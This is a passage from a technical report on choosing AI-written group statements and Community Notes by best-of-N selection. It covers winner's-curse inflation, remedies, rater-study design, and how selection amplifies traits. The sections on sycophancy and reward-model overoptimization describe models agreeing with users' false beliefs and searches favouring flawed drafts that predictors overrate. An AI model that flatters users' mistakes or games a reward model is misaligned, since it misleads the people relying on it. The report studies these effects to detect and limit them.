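| Second | 68 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| First | 62 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Expected approval | | 61.3 | 63.7 | 63.5 | 62.0 |

The predictor ranks the wrong candidate first, so selecting from all four does worse than selecting from two. A realistic test needs many questions, since a single pool could produce this result by chance. With 32 candidates and 50 raters from each of two groups, each question needs 3,200 ratings. Even if raters' approval is still rising at 32 candidates, that doesn't show that searching 100 would be safe, because a rarer flaw may not have appeared yet.

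### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is a smaller N. Going from 100 drafts to 16 lowers true approval by about 3 points in the equal-error example and raises it by more than 14 in the blind-spot example. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to find where the top of the ranking was bad, set a limit only in those cases, and tested it on the other half. Compared with always taking the best of 32, this raised accuracy by 9 percentage points on the six problem combinations and by less than 1 point over all 65. Setting limits this way requires real ratings of unpublished drafts.

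Softened selection picks a candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores:

chance of selection ∝ e^(β × score)

The operator chooses β. At zero, every candidate has the same chance of being selected, and as β grows, the method approaches best-of-N. With β = 10, candidates with predicted approval of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.60 have chances of 57, 35 and 8 percent. Aminian and colleagues find that this method helps most when the predictor is poor. With a good predictor, it loses some of the gain. In tests by Gui and colleagues, it did about as well as limiting N. It is also awkward to tell a group that its consensus statement was chosen partly at random and that a second run could produce a different one. Sriraman and Block instead penalize texts that the writing model would rarely produce, and prove that performance then doesn't decline as N grows.

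A pessimistic score lowers a draft's predicted approval to account for uncertainty. One way to compute it is to train several predictors and use their lowest estimate. If five predictors give one draft 82, 80, 78, 81 and 59, and another 72, 71, 73, 70 and 74, the first draft has the higher average but the second has the higher minimum. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) derives bounds for best-of-N with and without pessimism, and argues for pessimism. Pessimism is useful for divided groups because it deducts most from predictions for groups with little data, so a draft needs a higher prediction there to win. But running five predictors takes five times the computation, and good drafts that are unlike anything raters have seen will be marked down. Predictors trained on the same ratings may also make the same errors, in which case all five would give flawed drafts high scores.

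Operators can also shrink each group's prediction towards that group's average, with less reliable predictions shrinking more. Suppose both groups average 60, and the reliability is 0.8 for the majority and 0.2 for the minority. One draft has predictions of 80 for the majority and 64 for the minority, and another has 62 and 70. The first draft has the higher minimum, 64 to 62. After shrinking, the predictions are 76 and 60.8 for the first draft and 61.6 and 62 for the second, so the second now has the higher minimum, 61.6 to 60.8. Shrinking takes almost no computation, but the operator has to know the reliabilities, which again requires real ratings from both groups.

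A fresh second judge that played no part in choosing the winner gives an unbiased estimate of its score. In the equal-error example, the second judge's score for the best of 16 would average 1.25, the true value, not 2.50. If the second judge also chooses among several finalists, its top score becomes inflated too. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh test questions removed the average bias from the reported gains, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Using half of the test questions to choose and the other half to confirm did not improve the final results over whole runs. When ratings are scarce, *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) offers a method that uses all of them. The method picks the best candidate on one half of the data, scores it on the other, swaps the halves, and averages over 200 random splits. In the paper's test on the worst-scoring group in a multilingual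 task, the best candidate no longer appeared better than the one the search had kept. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, provide corrected margins of error for a winner, including when the candidates' errors are related, but these corrections don't improve the choice itself.

A second model may share the first one's errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which an accurate, well-calibrated model predicts a large benefit from its chosen option, but the real benefit is zero. Splitting the data doesn't help, because the model has the wrong form and is most wrong where data is sparse, which is where the search ends up. Asking real people from the group with the fewest ratings is a better check. With 64 of them and approval near 50 percent, the standard error is about 6 points, which is small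 enough to catch a statement with a predicted approval of 64 percent and a true approval of 45 percent.

If no candidate is clearly good enough, the program can abstain. If we treat Supernotes' average error of 0.09 as a standard deviation, an operator who wanted to be 95 percent sure of reaching 0.40 would need a predicted intercept of about 0.55, and a higher one after searching through a hundred candidates. Abstaining more often leaves more misleading posts without a note and more groups without a statement.

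## Testing chosen statements on people the model has not seen

An operator can test a selection system in four ways, each closer to real use than the one before. They can check whether the predictor's guesses match ratings people have already given, whether it finds the best of several existing texts, whether new people like the statements it selects, and how those statements do in public.

### Tests on existing ratings

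The Supernotes network predicted individual ratings with an AUC of 0.85. On the same data, De and colleagues got 0.71 with logistic regression, 0.72 with ridge regression, and 0.78 with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The network clearly learned something that the simpler models didn't, but a predictor can reach a high AUC without distinguishing between notes. If half of all raters mark 90 percent of notes Helpful and the other half mark only 10 percent Helpful, a predictor given only each rater's group gets an AUC of 0.90. The Supernotes network receives each rater's leniency as an input, which probably accounts for part of its 0.85. Leniency doesn't help with choosing between candidate notes, because a lenient rater is lenient towards all of them.

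The result also depends on how the operator divides the data. A random split puts some of a note's ratings in the training data and others in the test data. Because the 512 numbers that represent the note's text also identify it, the network can learn that this particular note is popular and use that to predict the remaining ratings. That doesn't help with a new candidate, which nobody has rated. De and colleagues therefore removed a note from the later periods if its ratings had started in an earlier one.

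The test data should be more recent than the training data, because only past ratings are available in real use. If the data are split only by note, the network could learn from March's ratings how people reacted to a news story and then use that to predict ratings from February. A stricter test would also keep all notes on the same post on the same side of the split, since they often make the same point. These splits do not hold out people, because the same volunteers may rate notes in every period.

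Ranking whole notes is a harder test, since errors about individual raters can add up. De and colleagues had simulated juries score 2,000 notes from the test period. The note with the highest predicted score also had the highest real score on 70 percent of posts, 1.94 times the rate expected from guessing. On posts with more than three notes, the figure was 49 percent, while guessing would be right at most a quarter of the time. Some of the misses may be due to errors in the real scores, because many notes have few ratings.

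This test is less informative about how well the predictor ranks a hundred similar drafts by one model. If the predictor makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.09, it correctly ranks two notes about 99 percent of the time when their real scores differ by 0.3, but only 59 percent of the time when they differ by 0.03. Selection also favours texts that the predictor overrates, as the previous section explained. Accuracy on ordinary notes is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on the selected texts, so the operator has to ask people about those texts.

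### What people preferred in the Supernotes experiments

De and colleagues recruited 42 English-speaking adults in the United States, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning. Each participant saw 12 posts from a pool of 100. The Supernote and the best existing note appeared under each post, in random order and without labels. Participants rated both notes and then chose the one they found more helpful, which produced 1,008 ratings and 504 choices.

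| | Supernote | Best existing note |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, from 0 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Chosen as more helpful | 75.2% | 24.8% |
| Chosen by participants who had rated both notes Helpful | 68.9% | 31.1% |
| Note intercept | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the 75.2 percent runs from 71 to 79, so the preference is well beyond chance. But it was measured on a favourable set of posts. The researchers took the best existing note one hour after the third note appeared, and left out posts where a note had already reached Helpful status. They also required the Supernote's predicted score to be above 0.40 and higher than the existing note's. These conditions make sense for a system that publishes only in such cases, but the result can't be extended to every post with a few failed notes. The pool also contained no videos or posts longer than 280 characters.

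This experiment can't show what the search contributed, since a Supernote could win just because GPT-4o-mini had merged several notes into one, with better wording and more sources. In a second test, 20 new participants therefore compared the Supernote with a random candidate for the same post. Each judged 20 of 40 posts, for 400 choices in total. They preferred the Supernote 61.5 percent of the time (confidence interval 57 to 66 percent). The same model had written both texts from the existing notes, so this is the best estimate of what selection added.

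By the Bradley-Terry formula, the two results imply that a random candidate would beat the best existing note about 65 percent of the time. The odds are about 3 to 1 in the first result (75.2 to 24.8) and about 1.6 to 1 in the second (61.5 to 38.5), and dividing the first by the second gives 1.9 to 1. By this calculation, merging the notes accounts for somewhat more of the advantage than choosing among a hundred versions does. The split is approximate because the two tests used different people and only some of the same posts.

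The 59.1 percent preference for Supernotes over random candidates from the same notes has a confidence interval with a lower bound of 50 percent, which would mean no preference. The evidence that selection helps is therefore weaker when the candidates contain the same information.

### Why the measured scores were lower than predicted

Every Supernote in the main experiment had a predicted intercept above 0.40, the threshold for Helpful status. The measured intercepts averaged 0.32, more than 0.08 below the average prediction.

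Overestimated scores for the winning candidates are an obvious explanation, especially because De and colleagues selected twice. The program first took the best of up to a hundred candidates, and the researchers then kept only posts where that candidate's predicted score was above 0.40. Both steps favour overestimates. If the random draws of the jurors' ratings add noise of 0.04, and the candidates' real scores differ by about as much, the best of a hundred would be overestimated by about 0.07. The second step also favours posts where an error raised every candidate's score equally.

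The small number of ratings could also explain part of the gap. Each Supernote had only about five, whereas Miller and colleagues found that notes on X effectively need ten to reach Helpful status. The Community Notes algorithm includes a penalty on the intercept, but the simulated jury's score does not. If a note deserves a score of 0.40 and its five raters are drawn at random from two equally large camps with rater factors of −1 and +1, the note usually gets between 0.38 and 0.39 with the penalties from 2022. But when all five raters come from the same camp, which happens one time in sixteen, the algorithm attributes most of their approval to their viewpoint. The average score over all possible groups of five is 0.37.

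The loss may be larger in practice. Li and Bakker recalculated the scores of notes on X using only people who had rated every note on a post, which left about eight ratings per note. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.21 for their AI-written notes and from 0.24 to 0.18 for human ones. The smaller sample also covered fewer posts, so the drop does not measure the loss alone.

Finally, the participants were not Community Notes volunteers. De and colleagues estimated each person's viewpoint and leniency from only about 22 ratings of existing notes, so the estimates are rough. If the participants were stricter than the volunteers and the estimates captured only part of that difference, the part they missed would lower the Supernotes' scores.

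The calculation probably put the Supernotes' intercept too low, at 0.32. The same participants rated the Supernotes 0.18 higher than the existing notes. If both intercepts came from these ratings, the overall mean and the raters' leniency would cancel out, and the intercepts should also differ by nearly 0.18, but they differ by only 0.08. The penalty may have reduced both scores much more than in the example above. Or the existing notes' average of 0.24 may have come mainly from ratings by volunteers on X, in which case adding 0.18 would put the Supernotes at about 0.42.

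The gap is therefore weak evidence of overoptimization, even though some inflation is likely after two rounds of selection. Ratings of random candidates could have shown the cause, but participants in the second test only chose between the two notes. If random candidates also scored below their predictions, the cause would be the raters or the calculation. If only the winners did, the cause would be selection. Until someone has measured this, an operator should not treat a predicted 0.40 as a sign that a note will reach Helpful status.

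### Training and selection in DeepMind's studies

Bakker and colleagues designed their 2022 evaluation to separate the effect of training the writer from the effect of selecting among its drafts. They compared four systems, all based on the same 70-billion-parameter model. Two used only a prompt, one with examples and one without. The third took a single draft from the trained writer, and the full system selected the best of sixteen drafts from that writer. New participants wrote opinions on new questions and then rated two statements from each system.

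The table covers only questions that initially divided the group. The middle column gives the share of discussions in which every participant at least somewhat agreed with one of the system's statements. The last column gives the share of statements that divided the group less than a plain position such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads."

| System | Unanimous agreement | Less divisive than the plain position |
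|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 33.8% | 54.6% |
| Prompt with examples | 31.6% | 53.1% |
| Trained writer, one draft | 31.9% | 58.8% |
| Trained writer, best of 16 | 40.8% | 65.6% |

Training the writer did not increase the rate of unanimous agreement, but selection raised it by nine percentage points. Training had the larger effect on agreement ratings in general. The trained writer raised the odds of a higher rating by about 49 percent compared with the prompt with examples, and selection raised them by another 13 percent. On topics absent from the training data, the increases were 42 and 30 percent. Perhaps training mostly produced better statements for people who were already fairly satisfied, while selection found versions that the last dissenter could accept.

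In one group of four discussing whether to ban smoking in the home, selection improved the ratings but did not produce a consensus. The trained writer's single draft supported a ban where children are present. One participant agreed, two were neutral and one disagreed. The selected statement supported a ban in public places but not in the home. Two participants strongly agreed, one somewhat agreed and one somewhat disagreed. The person who disagreed both times was the only one who had wanted a complete ban.

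Bakker and colleagues also compared their full system with a smaller version in which both models had 1.4 billion parameters. The full system won 59.4 percent of the comparisons, an effect they describe as similar in size to that of selection. In the Supernotes test, the selected text won 61.5 percent of the time. Across these two different systems, people seem to prefer a selected statement to an unselected one from the same writer in roughly six cases out of ten. Both results come from older models. A current model would start from better drafts, so selection may add less.

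Comparisons with human texts are harder to interpret. In another experiment, participants preferred the system's best statement to the best opinion from another group member 65 percent of the time, or 59.5 percent on new topics. But the group members had written to express their own views, not to represent the group.

Tessler and colleagues also compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators, which was a fairer test. They recruited 439 people in 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each group as its mediator. The mediators were trained to write group statements and received a bonus whenever the group preferred theirs. Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statement to the mediator's 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.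 The mediators were not professionals, and neither side could revise its statements after criticism. The machine's advantage was real but modest, and this comparison can't show whether it came from the model trained to write the statements or the simulated election used to choose among them.

Tessler and colleagues tested reduced versions of the system with 1,692 other participants. They later wrote that the simulated election, meaning the predictor together with the voting method, was most responsible for the strong endorsement. But the predictor was trained on rankings from thousands of people, and an election with an untrained predictor might achieve much less.

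In three groups of experiments on the revision step, participants preferred the revised statement to the first winner 68, 64 and 66 percent of the time. They might have valued it more only because they had put effort into a critique. As a control, the researchers had 245 new participants write critiques and then rate statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the critiques. Participants ranked that version's statements higher, so the critiques had improved the text.

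In these studies, the people who rated the statements had also supplied the opinions the predictor used. Testing on the same people is right for a consensus statement, which is meant for that group, but it doesn't show whether outsiders with similar views would accept the statement. Most participants also came from an online recruitment platform. Tessler and colleagues found similarly high endorsement among 200 people chosen to represent the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status.

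### What live use can and cannot show

Li and Bakker point out that recruited participants may guess what a study is about and answer accordingly. They also read every note researchers show them, while people on X may scroll past. Publishing the statements avoids both problems, but the operator loses control over the comparison. In Li and Bakker's field test, people often wrote their notes before the AI system could write its own, and the earlier notes collected more ratings. A rater may also learn something from one note that changes their opinion of the next.

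Live results also don't cover the drafts that a system discards. Miller and colleagues compare their Community Writer with all other AI writers together, without adjusting for cost or for the posts each could access, and acknowledge that this limits what the comparison can show about writing techniques. When both of their system's language models produced an acceptable note, the system could submit both on a randomly chosen 10 percent of posts. An operator could likewise submit a random candidate on a random share of posts to measure the effect of selection in public, though every extra note takes up volunteers' time.

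### A protocol for an operator

A test with recruited raters can answer most of the questions before anything is public:

1. Fix the predictor, the aggregation rule, the number of candidates, the main outcome and the rules for excluding raters before collecting any ratings. Bakker and colleagues had people rate each statement twice and excluded the 31 percent whose answers were too inconsistent. If such a rule removes more people from one group than from another, the results should mention it.
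2. Draw questions or posts at random from a period after the training data ends. Report how often the system abstained, so that results from the easier cases can't pass for results on all of them.
3. For each question, test the winner against a random candidate that passed the same filters. Add a single draft from the best available prompt, because the search is only worth its cost if it beats that too.
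4. Recruit new raters from each group. For a consensus statement, collect their opinions first and generate the candidates from those.
5. Hide where the texts came from and randomize their order. Ask raters whether they approve of each text before they choose between them. In Li and Bakker's data, people who rated an AI note and a human note on the same post gave both the same rating 71 percent of the time, so the choice adds information.
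6. Report approval and preference separately for each group, along with the predicted approval of every tested text.

Comparing predicted and measured approval for the winner and the random candidate shows how much the search inflated the winner's score. Suppose the winner's predicted approval is 75 percent and its measured approval is 64 percent, while the random candidate's figures are 62 and 58 percent. The predictor overestimated the winner by 11 points and the random candidate by 4, so selection accounts for 7 points of the winner's error, though it still raised measured approval by 6 points.

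The number of raters depends on the smallest difference that matters. Say the operator wants to detect a 10-point advantage, with 60 percent approval for the winner and 50 percent for the random candidate. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the number of people who need to rate both texts is

people per group = 7.84 × (share who approve of only one text − difference²) / difference²

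The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent risk and 0.84 to the 80 percent chance. If 20 percent of people approve only of the winner and 10 percent only of the random candidate, the result is 7.84 × (0.30 − 0.01) / 0.01, which rounds up to 228 people.

An operator who wants to show an advantage in both groups needs more. Two independent tests with an 80 percent chance each will both succeed only 64 percent of the time. Each needs a chance of about 90 percent, which raises the 7.84 to 10.5. Using different people for each text would take several times as many raters:

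| Design | Raters per group, one group tested | Raters per group, advantage in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Each person rates both texts | 228 | 305 |
| Different people rate each text | 770 | 1,030 |

These numbers assume that each person judges one question. If each person judges 12, far fewer people are needed, but 12 answers from one person contain less information than 12 answers from different people. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.05, the operator needs 1 + 11 × 0.05 = 1.55 times as many judgements. The 228 judgements become 354, which 30 people per group can provide. By the same calculation, the 252 choices from each side in the main Supernotes experiment are equivalent to about 163 independent ones. Detecting a 60 to 40 preference within one side requires 196 independent choices, so that experiment was slightly too small to draw separate conclusions about left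 and right.

The test's precision also depends on the number of questions. If the real advantage of selection varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, this variation alone gives a test on 10 questions a standard error of nearly 5 points, however many people take part. With 100 questions, that standard error falls to 1.5 points.

A small group may have too few members to recruit enough raters. If 60 raters each judge one question, and the same 30 percent approve of only one text, the test can reliably detect only differences of about 19 points. The operator should then publish the margin of error for that group instead of merging it with a larger one, because the combined average could hide the smaller group's disapproval.

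## What kinds of statement the search favours

Approval ratings measure how much people like the selected statements, but not how those statements differ from the rejected drafts. The selected statements might be longer, vaguer or less accurate. If the predictor has learned to score statements with such a trait higher, best-of-N selection makes the trait more common, even if nobody intended that.

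### How selection multiplies a trait

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for this effect. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way to train a language model on a reward model's scores.) For any trait that a draft can have or lack,

change in the trait's share = N × covariance(trait, U^(N−1))

U is the draft's position in the predictor's ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The covariance is positive if drafts with the trait have a higher average U^(N−1) than drafts without it. When N is large, this power gives nearly all the weight to drafts near the top of the ranking. With N = 16, a draft at the 95th percentile gets a weight of 0.46 and a draft at the median gets 0.00003.

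Suppose a trait appears in 40 percent of the drafts in the top tenth of the ranking and in 10 percent of the rest. It then appears in 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 10 = 13 percent of the whole pool. The winner comes from the top tenth unless all N drafts fall below it, which has probability 0.9^N.

| Drafts | Chance that the winner is from the top tenth | Share of winners with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13% |
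| 4 | 34% | 20% |
| 16 | 81% | 34% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 40% |

The share levels off at 40 percent only if the trait is equally common throughout the top tenth. If 80 percent of the drafts in the top hundredth have the trait, and the average for the top tenth is still 40 percent, then the share of winners with the trait is 37 percent when the search chooses from 16 drafts and 57 percent when it chooses from 64. A small search can therefore look harmless when a larger one would not be.

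Selection also makes some traits rarer. If a minority's specific demand appears in 13 percent of all drafts but only 2 percent of the top-scoring tenth, it will appear in about 4 percent of winners when each winner is chosen from N = 16 drafts.

The average score of drafts with a trait can be a misleading guide to how often they win. Suppose a fifth of all drafts propose an exact figure, such as a minimum wage of £15, and three in ten of these land in the top tenth of all drafts and the rest in the bottom half. Their average percentile is about 46, compared with 51 for the other drafts, so an exact figure seems to be a slight disadvantage. But these drafts make up 60 percent of the top tenth, and at N = 16 they win about 49 percent of the time.

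Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false. They took factual questions, added a hint that the user believed a wrong answer, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score. On those prompts, best-of-N selected agreeing responses more often as N grew. On the other prompts, it selected them less often as N grew.

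They also conjecture that reward models learn more of this bias when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because that person may share the mistake. They did not test this, but DeepMind collected its training data this way, from people who rated statements on questions they had just answered with their own opinion. The predictor is supposed to reward agreement with a rater's value judgements, but it may also learn to reward agreement with the rater's factual mistakes.

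An operator can check whether the search amplifies a trait without collecting any approval ratings. The operator labels the trait in all the drafts for, say, 100 questions, then compares its share among the drafts with that among the 100 winners. If the true share among winners is 34 percent, the measured share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a rise from 13 percent among the drafts would be obvious.

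### The suspicion that vague statements win

People worry most that the search will favour vague statements, because supporters and opponents can each read their own view into them. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), which proposes a method for expert panels, argues that seeking consensus can make answers more general and leave out conditions and minority insights. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure the effect.

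Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, expected to find that ambiguous proposals get more support from both sides. They define ambiguity as disagreement about what a text means in practice. Raters look at a statement and a concrete case, such as a specific change to sentencing rules, and judge whether the case is compatible with the statement and whether it contradicts it. A clear yes counts as 1, a clear no as 0, and a rater who can't say either gets 0.5. If p is the average over all raters, then

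disagreement on one case = 4 × p × (1 − p)

If 27 of 30 raters say yes and three say no, the disagreement is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. An even split gives 1, and so does a panel where every rater is unable to tell. The statement's ambiguity is the average disagreement across all the cases.

Because this takes so many judgements, Dong and colleagues mostly used simulated raters. GPT-5 wrote cases that fitted one statement but violated another, and invented 30 people with opposing interests. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered for each person. To check the method, they had real Republicans, Democrats and independents apply 20 university speech policies to 20 actual controversies. The simulated and human scores had a moderate rank correlation of 0.48. Asking language models directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much worse. For policies designed to sound clear but divide people, or to sound vague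 but unite them, the models' direct ratings were almost the reverse of the intended order. A filter that asks a model "Is this statement vague?" could therefore reject the wrong drafts.

The main test used four public discussions on Polis, one about regulating Uber in Taiwan and three about Austrian climate policy. Polis had sorted the participants in each discussion into two opinion groups, and the researchers measured a statement's support across both groups by the lower of the two approval rates. They included only statements that at least a fifth of each group had responded to, which left 63 to 133 statements per discussion.

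None of the four discussions showed a significant linear relationship between ambiguity and this support. When the researchers compared rankings and varied the minimum response rate, three discussions still showed no stable pattern. In the Austrian energy discussion, more ambiguous statements tended to have less of this support, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.30 across the minimum response rates at which the result was statistically significant. No discussion showed the stable positive relationship the researchers had expected.

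The null results don't rule out that a search favours vagueness, partly because noise in the simulated scores could hide a real relationship. If the scores are only as accurate here as they were for the university policies, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.14, which is too small to detect reliably with 63 or even 133 statements. The analysis also did not adjust for statement length or for errors in the machine translation of every statement into English. Finally, the participants wrote these statements themselves. A language model's drafts may be vague in other ways, and a search selects the most extreme of them.

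Dong and colleagues also scored 612 statements that did come from a search, the winners of participants' votes in a Habermas Machine experiment with a representative UK sample. In groups that had started out divided, fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous winners, more slightly agreed or were neutral, and the share who disagreed hardly changed. Ambiguity apparently weakened support for these statements somewhat without winning over opponents.

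This comparison can mislead because a deeply divided group has less to agree on, so it may both get a vaguer statement and like it less. The comparison also includes only winners, so it can't show whether they were vaguer than the drafts they beat. The public data from the experiment contain nearly 2,700 finalists, including those that lost the participants' votes, so researchers could compare winning and losing finalists. To study the search itself, they would also need the drafts that lost the simulated elections.

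Some evidence on the other side comes from an experiment in which people did the searching. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, asked 44 students to write policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should favour domestic job applicants. GPT-4.1 predicted how strongly each of 90 interviewed people would support a policy, and the students could revise their text and check the new prediction as often as they liked. The students whose policies got the most support received a $50 bonus. Some students could listen to the interviewees explain their views, while the others saw only the predicted levels of support.

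Both groups of students raised average predicted support from around 50 percent to between 70 and 75 percent. But the policies of the students who had not heard any reasons scored 0.35 out of 1 on quality, compared with 0.46 for the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. One of these students described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". A student who could hear the reasons concluded that "the less you say, it seems better".

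The quality score is the average of three parts: how specific the policy is, how well it justifies itself, and whether it acknowledges other views. The group averages imply that about four fifths of the gap came from acknowledging other views and only about a tenth from specificity. So students without access to the reasons wrote policies almost as specific as those of students with access, whatever they were trying to do. Nobody asked real people whether they supported the final policies, so the experiment shows how people behave when they optimize a prediction but doesn't test whether vague wording wins real approval.

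The search relies on the predictor's ratings, so it can favour vague statements even if people don't. PROSE, for example, needed a separate specificity score because language models overrated generic statements. If the predictor has the same fault, the search could still favour such statements despite the Polis results.

### Sources, context and length

In the main Supernotes experiment, De and colleagues also asked participants how far they agreed that each note had high-quality and relevant sources, was clear and correctly written, addressed all the post's key claims, provided important context, and was not argumentative, speculative or biased. Supernotes did better than the best existing notes on all five criteria. The differences were largest for context and sources, as one would expect when a model merges several notes and their links into one.

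These ratings apply to the whole system rather than to the search alone. The follow-up test against random candidates did not measure the five traits, so nobody knows which of them selection strengthened. The ratings may also partly reflect general liking, since people who find a note helpful may rate its sources generously too. Accuracy is not one of the five traits. The trait about context stood in for several Community Notes tags, including "Incorrect information", but a note can provide what looks like important context and still be wrong.

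Tessler and colleagues had 155 outsiders compare the Habermas Machine's statements with those of the human mediators. The outsiders found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, more logical and better at expressing the majority's view. Their ratings didn't differ significantly on whether the statements were fair summaries, included the minority's view or were polarizing. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search either. But the predictor was trained partly on ratings of quality and partly on participants' rankings, which were affected by the length of the statements. The search may therefore favour long and well-written drafts, apart from any compromise they contain.

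### Fit to the group and the weight of minorities

A well-written statement could win approval from almost anyone without reflecting the opinions of the group it was written for. If so, when Bakker and colleagues left some people's opinions out of a statement, those people should have agreed with it as much as the people whose opinions were included.

People whose opinions were excluded agreed with the statements less, by 0.47 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), while the gap for quality was only 0.10. The statements did fit the group, although the difference in agreement is modest. Excluded people often share views with someone whose opinion was included, so the agreement gap would understate the system's sensitivity to opinions. The writing model and the predictor both use the opinions, so the test can't separate their contributions. Bakker and colleagues say they don't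 know exactly why people preferred the selected statements, which also received more top ratings for quality. They warn that if people treat quality as a proxy for agreement, confident or authoritative writers could gain extra influence.

The Habermas Machine's statements could suit a group on average and still underrepresent its minority. To check this, Tessler and colleagues used embeddings to place each text on a line between "Yes, I agree" and "No, I disagree" with the proposal under discussion. They then calculated which mix of majority and minority opinions best reproduced the position of the group's statement. Minorities made up 29 percent of participants on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the groups criticized these statements, the minority's weight rose to 0.36 in the revised versions.

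If the majority's opinions are at +1 and the minority's at −1, a minority weight of 0.29 puts the statement at 0.42 and a weight of 0.36 puts it at 0.28. This clear shift towards the minority is evidence against the fear that a majority-based voting rule will produce statements that ignore everyone else. However, the measure only describes where a statement lies between yes and no. A completely noncommittal statement would be at 0 and give the minority a weight of 0.5, even if it contained none of the minority's arguments, so some of the increase could come from softer wording. The weights are also averages, so they do not provide the guarantee for every group that Chooi and colleagues ask for.

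### Approval and accuracy

Selecting for approval also selects for accuracy if raters can recognize errors and care about them. Cross-group approval has an advantage over ordinary popularity here, because when a false claim helps one side, the other has a reason to look for the mistake and object.

That protection fails when both sides believe the same false thing, for example when people of every party wrongly attribute a quotation to Abraham Lincoln. It also fails when nobody looks closely, such as when a note cites a long court ruling that doesn't support its claim. The opposite problem occurs when one side resents a true statement, because the search then favours a draft that leaves it out.

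Many consensus statements mix facts with values. "We want more police on the streets because crime is rising" can accurately report a group's view even if crime is falling. Fact-checking can expose the false premise, but it can't establish whether the group is right to want more police. Neither DeepMind system checked for false premises. Bakker and colleagues did not train theirs for factual accuracy, although they read through its statements and found them broadly accurate. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine can't check facts and may produce an ill-informed statement from ill-informed opinions.

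An operator can add a separate factual check before selection. Suppose the trait in the earlier example is a false claim that both sides like, so that it appears in 13 percent of drafts and 34 percent of winners at N = 16. A check catches 80 percent of the false drafts and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the accurate ones:

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| False drafts in the pool | 13% | 3% |
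| False winners, N = 16 | 34% | 9% |
| False winners, N = 64 | 40% | 12% |

The check helps a great deal, but the false drafts it misses make up a larger share of the winners than of the drafts that passed. An operator who inspected a random sample of the drafts that passed would find 3 percent false and could easily assume the same of the published statements. The table also assumes that the check is equally likely to miss a false draft whatever its score. If the most convincing false drafts are more likely both to pass the check and to receive a high predicted score, more of the winners will be false than the table shows. Checking the final winner again, with a different method or a person, is therefore more useful than checking more of the pool.

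A note can pass a perfect check of its individual claims and still fail to correct a misleading post. In the medical-debt case, a note could truthfully report the plan to keep such debt off credit reports but never mention that Biden couldn't cancel the debt on his own, so readers could still believe the post. The check therefore also has to cover whether the note answers the misleading claim.

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the score instead of filtering the drafts. When a prompt contains a false belief, their method subtracts a penalty from every response that agrees with it. They set the penalty just high enough that training on the score makes the model no more likely to agree than it was before. They prove that this is the smallest change to the trained model that prevents the increase, but they do not test the method. A similar penalty in best-of-N would at most undo the amplification,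 so in the example 13 percent of the winners would still be false. The program must also identify which beliefs are false and detect agreement that is only implied, and a search will find drafts that the detector misclassifies.

Filters and penalties do not make people approve of an accurate statement they dislike, which is a familiar problem for Community Notes on X. If the only drafts with high predicted approval are false or evasive, the operator must either publish an accurate statement that one side will probably reject or publish nothing.

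## AI-written Community Notes on X

On X, anyone who runs an AI note writer must repeatedly choose between submitting a note that one side may reject and submitting nothing. AI accounts may propose Community Notes but can't rate them, and the rating form labels notes from AI accounts for human contributors. Operators use the AI Note Writer API, which supplies posts and accepts notes, and its rules penalize failed notes.

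### Admission, quotas and feeds

Miller and colleagues describe three checks that a new AI account must pass on its latest 50 test notes before contributors see any of its work. At least 95 percent of the notes need working links, and at least 98 percent must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a small language model that X trained on past ratings. It predicts whether people will find a note helpful, based on whether the note addresses the post's claims and avoids opinion. At least 30 percent of the test notes must score above the 20th percentile of real Helpful notes, and no more than 30 percent may score below the 5th. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, only five failed the ClaimOpinion check, and 32 went on to submit notes to raters.

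After admission, an account's daily quota depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes submitted

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 2% | 6 |
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Notes still at Needs More Ratings lower the hit rate. The two-week calculation leaves out those with fewer than ten ratings, so that operators don't lose quota for choosing posts few people saw. A new account starts at ten notes a day, and an account with eight Not Helpful verdicts among its last ten drops to two. Human contributors, who have no such quota, average a hit rate of about 1.4 percent on notes with enough ratings. An AI account with that hit rate could submit only the minimum of five notes a day.

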